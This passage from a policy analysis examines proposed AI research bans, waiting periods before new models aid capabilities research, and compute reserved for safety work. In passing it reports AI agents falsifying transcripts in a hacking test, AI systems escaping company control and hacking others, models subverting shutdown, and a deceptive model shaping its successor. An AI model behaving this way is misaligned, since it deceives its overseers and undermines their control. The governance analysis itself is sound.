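Scher and colleagues clearly want alignment research to happen, and in an appendix they imagine the world turning its resources to it once the treaty is in place. They are much less keen on having AI systems do this research, because systems capable enough to help might themselves be unsafe. A regulator who shared these views would probably allow most small alignment projects. But researchers would be relying on the regulator's sympathy, when it would be easy to add a clause to the treaty exempting such projects.

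### One discovery under two versions

MIRI's ideas also appear on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The website's *Article VIII* is much broader. It restricts advances in the methods used to create frontier models if those advances would improve "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", even if the gain is not significant or dramatic. It makes no exception for research on specific applications.

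Suppose an interpretability team studies how a small language model learns to tell true statements from false ones. The team finds that certain passages teach the model this distinction, and that showing the model those passages first cuts total training compute by 20%. That is about the saving reported for Hyena, one of the designs that drew on interpretability research.

The website's version would cover this discovery, even if the saving were only 1%, because it makes AI development more efficient. The team would have to wait to learn whether its work was controlled or banned, and if it was banned, the team could not publish it or teach it to students.

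Under the treaty paper's wording, the team could probably publish, since few people would call 20% a dramatic reduction. But Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban must cover *all* research that might make AI more efficient to train. A court would probably follow the treaty's wording, though a worried regulator might follow the commentary.

A good argument for the broader version is that modest gains compound. Five successive 20% reductions in the compute needed would cut it by about two-thirds, which is roughly the progress the field has been making each year. A law that did not cover modest gains could miss most of the progress it was meant to stop.

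The broader version would also restrict a great deal of safety research. For example, learning from human feedback would have been restricted from the start because it made models more useful. The website's version also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, including kinds that somebody might pursue because they would be easier to understand and control. The treaty paper restricts such work only if it would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine inspections.

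The approved list would partly solve this problem. Even if the team published its discovery, no company in a member country could use the new training order in a run above 10²² operations until the technical body had approved it. The list would not stop people from using it in smaller runs or in countries outside the treaty. But it would let the interpretability team keep working while limiting what others could do with the result, which seems better than trying to predict which studies of a model will be useful.

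### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence. Under their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI system would qualify as superintelligence if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

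*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report from later that month, describes the threshold as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. This may only be a paraphrase, but the difference matters because a model as good as an ordinary office worker at most tasks might match human performance without exceeding that of experts.

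The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban or the pause would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Its supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on safety systems at OpenAI, whose field the pause could affect.

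The sponsors also want to ban systems with certain dangerous traits, such as subverting shutdown commands, according to their announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The summary says the new department would supervise the removal of the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Neither document mentions an exemption for research. To remove a dangerous ability, researchers have to find it, work out what causes it, and test whether it is gone. They might train a small model to resist being shut down so they can study how to prevent this, and that model would have one of the traits the sponsors want to ban. The new department could perhaps allow such work, but a researcher who risked 20 years in prison would want the statute to permit it explicitly.

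The phrase about systems that someone could "easily" modify creates another problem. If evaluators showed that a small change would bring a company's model up to human level, they would also produce evidence that the company had broken the law, so the company would have a strong reason to test its models' capabilities less thoroughly. A clause requiring thorough testing and giving some protection to companies that promptly report the results would help.

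Critics think the ban would cover AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, existing systems have the traits the bill would outlaw. This is a fair reading, because the sponsors justify the bill partly by pointing to AI systems that escaped their companies' control and hacked into other companies. If the bill prohibits AI that can carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, it would apply to some existing models.

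Sanders and Casar do not appear to have answered this objection directly. Their best answer may be that the bill is meant to cover dangerous systems that already exist. In the announcement, Casar calls for an immediate ban on AI "too powerful to control", and the sponsors complain that companies have not kept their promises to stop when their technology became unsafe. The summary also distinguishes removing dangerous abilities from destroying superintelligence, so the owner of an existing model might be allowed to repair it. That would be reasonable, but a definition based on matching human performance could still require the owner to destroy a useful and fairly harmless model.

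In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of AI companies, wants a federal AI agency and would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The act's sponsors do want the United States to seek international agreements.

### Choosing what to ban

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly human abilities across all kinds of tasks.) The post argues that a law has to act before the harm occurs, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. Nuclear treaties worked better because they banned specific things that come before a bomb. The post recommends clear thresholds of this kind for AI, with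 strict liability, meaning a company would be responsible for crossing one whatever it intended.

The criticism is weaker against a law about what a system *could* do, since a regulator can act on a forecast. But the forecast may be almost impossible to prove. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a model could overthrow the government without something dangerously close to a demonstration. MIRI's treaty also defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, but inspectors would rarely have to apply that definition because they could enforce the compute limits instead.

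Strict liability suits a limit on compute, because a company can count its operations and stop before the limit. It would be much harsher if applied to discoveries. The interpretability team did not know that its study would make training cheaper, and punishing it for finding out would discourage safety research without making anyone more careful. A law could hold companies strictly liable for the size of their training runs, while punishing researchers only if they hid a restricted discovery or went on developing it.

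A more selective ban could avoid restricting most safety research. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes an international project with a monopoly on certain large training runs. The monopoly would cover a run only if it both passed a compute threshold and aimed to produce AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build AI for cancer screening, and governments would subsidise AI for forecasting or for finding agreements that benefit both sides.

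Forethought, a research organisation, worries most about AI systems that can do AI research, because they could make every other capability arrive too quickly for society to respond. Under its plan, most interpretability work would not need an exemption, since it involves no large training run. The honesty experiment would probably be allowed too, unless it made the model much better at designing other AI systems. But a company that wanted to train a large model to do alignment research would run into the plan's limits, because alignment research requires many of the same skills as capabilities research.

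One commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could draw a clear line around AI that meaningfully automates AI research. Forethought had already answered in the proposal that the law forbids fraud without listing every kind. Only a handful of companies could afford training runs above the compute threshold, so regulators could test the models repeatedly during training or place supervisors inside the companies. This is a good answer for a few enormous projects, but it would be weaker if the threshold had to fall as training became more efficient, because many more companies would then need supervision.

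The bigger weakness, which Forethought admits, is that outsiders could retrain a permitted model to do something prohibited. Forethought also admits that the list of dangerous capabilities might be incomplete, but it thinks the benefits of helpful AI could justify a little extra risk. MIRI's researchers would probably disagree, since they expect a single mistake to be fatal. Much of the disagreement about how broad a ban should be comes from such differing views of how dangerous superintelligence is, which better drafting cannot resolve.

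### Prior restraint and the Atomic Energy Act

An American ban would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher expect classifying AI research as secret to run into serious legal trouble. Their prediction is more significant because Scher also worked on MIRI's treaty.

Such a rule would be a classic prior restraint (a ban on speech in advance), which courts allow only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment would protect academic research and probably commercial research, though perhaps less strongly.

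The government would have a weak case against the interpretability team's discovery. The harm might well be irreparable if somebody eventually built an uncontrollable AI, but it would not be direct, because other people would first have to combine the discovery with many others and spend a great deal of money on chips. It would also be hard to call the danger immediate when it might be years away. The government would have a stronger case against a paper explaining how to train a very dangerous model on home computers, because no inspector could intervene later.

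A licence for large training runs or for releasing a model should be easier to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as an administrative restraint, which can be lawful if it has proper procedural safeguards. The lack of such safeguards counted against the government in *Bernstein*. An emergency change under MIRI's treaty would have a thirty-day limit, but the treaty gives researchers no way to challenge the change in court, so Congress would have to provide one.

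Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might begin a ban by restricting research funding and publication. The American government can usually decide what research to pay for, but AI companies do not need its money. Restricting publication could affect the companies, but it is the measure most likely to fail in court.

Supporters of secrecy point to nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 automatically restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" unless officials decided publication was safe. The rule is known as "born secret" because it can apply to an idea as soon as someone has it, even in a private laboratory. Mark and Scher suggest agencies could classify dangerous AI research similarly.

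Secrecy may have seriously slowed the German nuclear programme. In 1940, before any such law existed, American physicists voluntarily withheld a paper showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

The comparison with AI is still fairly weak. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the basic science behind the bomb was already public, that building one required enormous infrastructure, and that secrecy may have helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons only indirectly. These points support controlling chips more than classifying papers. AI knowledge is also far more widespread. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and about 70,000 attend its leading conferences.

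The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article, but similar information appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case. Applying the rule to a method that cuts AI training costs by 20% would be much more legally uncertain than applying it to hydrogen bombs.

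The nuclear system does allow some sharing of restricted information, which would suit safety research. Congress changed the law in 1954 so that private companies could receive some of this information and build a civilian nuclear industry. An AI law could likewise let approved alignment researchers share dangerous results with each other, which a complete ban on the research would prevent. But the company that made a discovery would normally be allowed to know about it, and could use it to train its next model unless the law also restricted what the company could do with it.

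## Waiting periods before new models may be used for capabilities research

A law could also allow AI research but restrict which models a company may use for it. Under a waiting period, a company that has just trained a frontier model can test it, sell it and use it for office work, but for a fixed time it cannot use the model to build a better one and has to use an older model for that work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed such a waiting period on 30 November as one of five principles for a federal AI law. It is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding what is happening. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

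### How a wait slows self-improvement

Suppose a company finishes training model B on 1 March, and its researchers have been using model A until then. Without a waiting period, they can start using B to help design model C the same day. Because B is better at this work than A, they finish C sooner, and can then use C to speed up work on D. With a 60-day wait, they can use only A until 30 April. Research on C continues during the wait, but only as fast as the researchers can manage with A.

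AI already seems to speed up this research considerably. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's rough estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period for new models with "significantly greater capabilities", during which they could not be "used to enhance the capabilities" of their successors (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

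Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

### What the wording allows

Neither passage mentions safety research, but it is implicitly allowed during the wait because the restriction covers only capabilities research.

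The passages also don't specify who decides whether a particular use breaks the rule. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to admit embedded auditors, who would be the obvious candidates. During Anthropic's own waiting period, Anthropic presumably decides, though METR has employee-level access to the company and might notice a breach.

Anthropic's promise is a purpose test, because it depends on what the research is "aimed at". The wording doesn't include "solely" or "primarily", so it is unclear how the promise applies to work with two aims, such as the honesty experiment. A new model could not help with that experiment if any capability aim counts, but it probably could if only the main aim counts.

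The proposed law's phrase "used to enhance" could also be read to cover any use that results in better capabilities, whatever its purpose. Suppose a new model helps an interpretability team, and the team's findings unexpectedly make the next model better at mathematics. This use would be consistent with Anthropic's promise, but it might violate the law.

Other gaps would be more useful to someone trying to get around the rule. Anthropic's wait starts after training, so read literally, it does not cover an unfinished version of the model, even if that version is already better than the company's other models. A model that beats Anthropic's older models but not a rival's might not "advance the frontier", so the wait might not apply to it.

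The promise also binds only Anthropic, so a competitor could pay for access to the new model and use it for capabilities research on the first day it is available. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes waiting periods that apply only to the developer from "uniform" ones that also apply to outside users. The gap in Anthropic's promise matters less for now because the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

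### Five uses of a new model

Suppose the company with the honesty experiment makes the same 14-day promise and finishes training a new model on 1 March.

On 2 March an engineer asks the new model to fix a bug in the code that will train its successor. This request should wait, because the repair is meant to make the successor better. The company could argue that fixing bugs is maintenance, not research, and Amodei lends this some support by calling jobs such as writing code to filter data "mundane and unremarkable". But a much more capable model would speed up many mundane jobs, and the older model can do them during the waiting period.

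A safety researcher then asks the model to design an experiment on whether AI systems hide mistakes from their trainers. The promise allows this if the researcher only wants to know the answer. If the company also plans to use whatever works to train its next product, the design and a small trial could go ahead, but the new model should not help with the product until the waiting period ends.

The safety team also wants the model to write 100,000 examples of an AI admitting an error, which the company would use to make the successor less deceptive. The promise allows this because the aim is safety, but it is probably the use that most deserves to wait. The examples show how a stronger model reasons, so the successor may gain some of that ability as well as becoming more honest. If the new model is itself deceptive, it would also be shaping its successor before its own testing was finished.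 The AI Futures Project likes delays partly because they postpone the point at which AI systems could "align the next model to themselves".

The best use of the 14 days is to evaluate the new model. The company might also use the new model to write and grade tests for other models. That is safety work too, but the company could train its products on those tests as soon as the wait ended, unless the rule forbade it.

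Finally, suppose an engineer asks the model to double the speed of the software that both the safety and capabilities teams use to run experiments. If the safety team made the request, the aim is arguably safety, but the capabilities team would benefit the next morning. The company could give only the safety team the faster version until 15 March. If the company decided this was too inconvenient, an inspector would have reason to doubt that the work was mainly for safety.

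### The same agents on both kinds of work

Safety and capabilities uses of a new model are difficult to separate because the same agent can do both kinds of work. For example, a coding agent that can repair a safety monitor can also repair a training run. Lifland notes that AI companies plan to use AI to speed up safety research, although he finds the plans "nebulous". Amodei expects the same AI systems, "pointed in the right direction", to be among the best defences against dangerous AI.

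Human researchers' skills transfer as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have recently switched from capabilities research to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following, including some of the company's most senior capabilities leads. An agent can make the same switch as soon as someone gives it a new instruction.

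An inspector can read that instruction. A human researcher may never write down why they ran an experiment, but an agent usually gets its assignment in text, and the company can log every file it changes. A purpose test might therefore work better for agents than for people. Someone could still easily add "for safety research" to every assignment, so the inspector should compare the assignment with the changes the agent made and with who used them. The logs also need protection, because the agents in OpenAI's hacking test falsified parts of some transcripts.

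A company could avoid the logs by running forbidden work on unmonitored computers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that enforcing even a simple delay requires verified records of how a company uses its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a database of jobs, with details such as each job's user, chips, model and data. An auditor could search it for the new model's name and find the jobs that used the model during the waiting period.

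### Rules that depend less on purpose

The AI Futures Project had already suggested a much longer wait. Companies could conduct AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases in 2026 was 49 days, so researchers might be working with a model five or six releases old.

Under this activity test, auditors would judge from what a model did whether it had conducted or assisted AI research, regardless of the purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. The rule would have the most effect if AI began improving very quickly, because nine-month-old models would then be far behind the newest ones. People who doubt that this will happen might accept the rule because they would expect it to impose little burden.

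If the AI Futures Project dropped its preferred carve-outs as too easy to game, the waiting period would also apply to safety research. A company could presumably still test its new model, because a model that takes a test is not assisting the researchers. But the company could not use the model to design an alignment experiment or to watch other agents for signs of sabotage. One compromise would exempt safety research only if it used a reserved share of compute and its results were published.

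annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a shorter wait with a stricter rule. The company would send an auditor a hash, or fingerprint, of the new model's weights. For a set number of days afterwards, it could use that version internally only for safety testing, although it could go on training it. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. This fixes the starting date and covers unfinished versions. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

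The table compares these rules with Anthropic's promise.

| Use of the new model | Anthropic's 14-day promise | Nine-month rule without carve-outs | Safety testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing training code | Probably barred | Barred | Barred |
| Designing an alignment experiment | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Writing data to reduce deception | Probably allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Taking an evaluation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
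| Writing evaluations for other models | Allowed | Barred | Unclear |
| Speeding up shared research tools | Unclear | Barred | Barred |

A strict rule does little harm to safety research if the wait is short, because an alignment team loses very little by using the previous model for another 14 days. Anthropic could therefore restrict its new models to safety testing for that time and avoid most of the arguments about whether a project is for safety or capabilities. The same restriction would seriously hinder the team if it lasted nine months. Safety researchers would then need exemptions more, but companies would also have more reason to abuse them.

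Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Anyone could check whether a model had been released, but the rule would make safety research depend on a commercial decision. Under it, Anthropic's pause on general releases would also keep its new models from its own alignment researchers. A company in a hurry to start capabilities research would have a reason to release a model too soon.

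### How much time a wait would buy

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

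The delay is longer than a single wait because each new model has to wait in turn. It is still fairly short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström's simpler calculation assumes instead that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, the total delay is then 6 × 14 = 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure.

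Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They also come from the same family of models as Gould and Bostock's figures, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

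For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could train a series of slightly better models, each just below that threshold, and use each immediately. annawang's rule would prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one to complete its wait. Any capabilities work that passed as safety research would shorten the delay further.

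Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues during the postponement. A 14-day wait for every new model would delay dangerous capabilities by more.

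Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" he hoped for in his first essay. Lifland wants a longer waiting period, and elifland and romeo would ideally combine a waiting period with a cap on the compute used for capabilities research. They expect the cap to slow progress immediately and the waiting period to have a larger effect in the long run.

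### The case for starting with 14 days

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the gap between the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from competitors and investors. Häggström is much harsher, arguing that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices, because leading requires Anthropic to race, which encourages the others to race too.

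Amodei replies that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. The company's position would be more convincing if it said what would lead it to lengthen the delay.

Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. He still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice. This seems right, because a company that has never kept a new model away from its capabilities researchers will probably make mistakes the first time, and mistakes during a 14-day trial do little harm. Anthropic's staff will soon have to decide on real requests to fix training code or speed up shared tools. If Anthropic or METR published those decisions, lawmakers could see which uses people disagreed about before writing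 a 90-day wait into law.

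## Compute reserved for safety research

A waiting period limits which models a company can use for capabilities research, but it does not give safety researchers any more chips. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a rule that would give them more by requiring each frontier company to devote minimum shares of its compute to particular uses. Under the main version, the company would have to publish its work on a project, so an inspector would not have to decide whether the project was safety research.

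### How the rule would divide a company's chips

A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run existing models for outside customers, so that it could keep earning money. At least 25% would have to go to safety research whose code and results the company publishes, or to outside non-profits that work on AI safety. The company could use the remaining 5% for secret capabilities research. These percentages are only examples. A regulator would keep testing companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if capabilities were growing too quickly.

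Serving customers can also help a company train its next model. An outside firm could use the current model to write training data and sell the data back to the company, or the company could train on its customers' conversations. The proposal would forbid both, and auditors with extensive access to the company would check that the 70% went to customers.

The company with the honesty experiment could use either of the two research shares. If it used the 25% share, it would have to publish its training method and its results, including any improvement in mathematics. If it considered the method too valuable to give away, it could use the 5% share, which would also have to cover all its capabilities research. The auditors would check only which share the company used and, for the 25% share, whether it had published the method and results.

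The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code from the experiments they publish, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, so that they still use their best code in those experiments. Safety researchers could ask the auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and would have to make sure that the company still published any progress on capabilities.

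The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the research advanced safety without advancing capabilities too much, and then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%.

### Whether publication would deter capabilities research

The proposal assumes that a company will not want to pay for discoveries its rivals can use. But the company has to spend the 25% on published research anyway, so a capabilities project costs it no more than a safety project. This weakens its incentive to avoid capabilities research. It only has to decide which result it would rather have, given that its rivals will have it too.

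A market leader would probably choose safety research, since publishing a better training method would help its rivals catch up. A company in fourth place has no lead to protect, so it might prefer a training method that improves every company's products, including its own, to a safety result that doesn't improve any. Because the work would be published, engineers at other companies would at least notice if a series of "safety" papers was mostly about cheaper training.

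Publication is also a poor deterrent when rivals cannot use the result. A training method might work only with the company's private data, or with the architecture it is allowed to redact. The proposal requires companies to publish code and results but does not clearly require them to publish the trained model. A company could explain how it built a more capable model and still stay months ahead because nobody else has a copy. The proposal sets no deadline for publication either, so a company could use a discovery for some time before sharing it. A law could easily set a deadline, but forcing companies to release powerful models would create new dangers.

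No incentive prevents accidental spillover. If the honesty team unexpectedly finds a way to make models much better at mathematics, publishing the method gives it to every company in the world. The leading company would have used it anyway, so the frontier might not move much faster, but more companies would be close behind. This could shorten the time that the United States could slow down before China catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because Chinese companies rely on American discoveries.

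The redactions also bring back some of the classification that publication was supposed to replace. An auditor still has to judge whether each withheld file contains progress on capabilities, although there are fewer files to judge. Capability evaluations would be the hardest cases. Nobody should publish a model's detailed advice on making a pathogen, and a published set of hacking tasks can also be used to train models. The auditors could approve redactions for both, but then the work that overlaps most with capabilities research would stay secret.

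### The case for publishing all AI research

The AI Futures Project has also proposed an international deal called Plan A, under which companies would publish all their AI research. Roughly speaking, anyone could see what the companies' researchers see and run the experiments they can run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

An employee of METR makes the case from experience in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When METR investigated the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, it had to show how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether a model used a particular worrying design, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for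 months only a few people at METR could discuss everything they had learned.

Under full transparency, outsiders would not have to know in advance what to ask. Researchers at rival companies could also read the code, and they have the expertise to recognize a violation and a motive to complain about it. Lawmakers could then write broader rules, because a company that broke the spirit of a rule would have trouble hiding it. Planned Obsolescence concedes that the policy would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China, and expects that governments will have to settle for outside auditors.

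Some critics of Plan A consider the spread of ideas the main danger. They fear that researchers will find an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would be useless once that algorithm was public. Plan A would require publication, but these critics would restrict it, as MIRI's draft treaty would for prohibited research.

Supporters of transparency reply that companies will put less effort into seeking discoveries they cannot keep to themselves. The historical evidence for this is limited. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it. A better reply is that secrecy would not make such an algorithm safe. If only the American and Chinese governments knew about it, each could use it without the other finding out, and outside scientists could not warn the public.

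Much of this disagreement depends on whether the next dangerous advance will be an idea that takes little compute to use or one that takes enormous amounts. Governments can still control the chips after a compute-intensive idea is public, but a duty to publish could be disastrous if the idea needs little compute. The August proposal carries less of this risk because it requires publication only for the safety share. The AI Futures Project thinks it would be less desirable for the United States to publish all its AI research unilaterally than as part of a deal.

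### Auditors who classify the research

The AI Futures Project considers another version competitive with the one it prefers. Under it, companies would still have to reserve compute for safety research but could keep the work secret. Auditors would verify that the work was safety research and estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability discoveries in its frontier models. Regulators would adjust the minimum amount of compute companies must reserve based on this estimate.

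This version would let the honesty team use the company's newest code and would keep any gain in mathematics from spreading. But the auditors would have to draw the distinction that the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find very difficult. They would also have to estimate a discovery's value before the company used it. Access to internal discussions would help, since engineers who found something valuable would probably tell their colleagues.

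By November, the group was putting more effort into classification. A detailed plan by Dean and Larsen would cap the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety. AI systems and human reviewers would classify a company's computing jobs. A job with "any positive capabilities effects" would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. The honesty experiment would therefore count against the cap.

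Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with an imaginary company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities and 19% for serving customers. Under the cap, capabilities would fall to 20%, customers' share would rise to 51%, and research with little effect on capabilities would rise from 4% to 11%. The company might publish its accounts every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the accounts. With extra security measures, Dean and Larsen think the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year.

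The definition leaves unclear how to classify research with a very small positive effect. "Any" positive effect counts as capabilities, yet the plan describes non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition, but say this matters little as long as the cap covers all research with a large effect.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a fuller definition. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They note that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does. They exclude some work partly so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety, but suggest dropping the exclusion for narrow safety work if it makes the definition too hard to apply.

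A strict definition of safety research does less damage under a cap than under a ban, because a company can still run a safety project that auditors count as capabilities research. The project would use up part of the company's allowance, however, so managers may favor more profitable projects instead. A separate minimum for safety research would protect the safety team from that competition, but only if someone could determine which projects counted toward it.

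Westover and Sheffield also treat jobs that need little compute as negligible. This makes sense for dividing up chips, but a cap on compute would hardly have slowed low-compute experiments like the ones that led to H3.

IFP, a think tank, proposes a conditional version that would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If one of them passed a set threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. Regulators would have less research to classify, but they would need to notice in time that a company had passed a threshold.

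### What today's accounts can tell an auditor

All these rules depend on records that companies have only begun to keep. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how much AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

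The figure is useful but would not satisfy an auditor. It covers a single week, and Gan (2026), an economist, notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that it relies on best-effort labels. A company that labelled the honesty experiment "safety" one week and "training" the next could change the total without changing how it used its chips. An auditor would also need records of individual workloads, but Gan quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which says that the company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

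IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cautions that the percentage does not measure its total effort on safety research, which usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. This is reasonable, and it is also an argument against a high minimum. A safety team short of people or ideas might waste the extra compute or use it for work that only looks like safety research. The AI Futures Project replies that some safety research needs a lot of compute, and that companies could donate what they cannot use.

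By Gan's reading of the same filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with the 70% for outside customers in the August proposal. If research used all the rest, 6% of research compute would be about 4% of the company's compute. The true share is probably lower, because free users and internal work also use some of the rest. Even the 5% starting minimum would therefore require a small increase, and 25% would be about six times the 4% estimate.

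Anthropic plans to have its embedded auditors monitor figures like these. Lifland would make verified accounts the first step towards slowing AI development, before any particular limit. Outsiders can learn little from publications alone. Finke compared three companies' published research in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* and acknowledged that the analysis's biggest fault was counting every item equally, regardless of the effort behind it. Six AI and chip companies joined a White House accord in September that provides for independent audits, but Gan notes that it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

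Without clear accounts, a company can fail to deliver the compute it promised, as OpenAI reportedly did. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, the team never received anything close to that. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left.

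One of these people said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The team could hardly prove in the first year that the company had broken its promise, because most of the compute might not be due until the fourth. The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. A law should therefore require a share of *current* compute and measure it over a short period, such as two weeks.

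### How much spillover would weaken the limit

Gan's model gives a rough idea of what mistakes in these accounts would cost. It assumes that research speeds up with compute, but with diminishing returns. If capabilities research normally gets a share *x*₀ of a company's compute and a law reduces this to *x*, the pace of research becomes

(*x* / *x*₀)^0.5

of normal. The exponent means taking a square root, so a company with a quarter of its usual research compute would work at half its usual pace.

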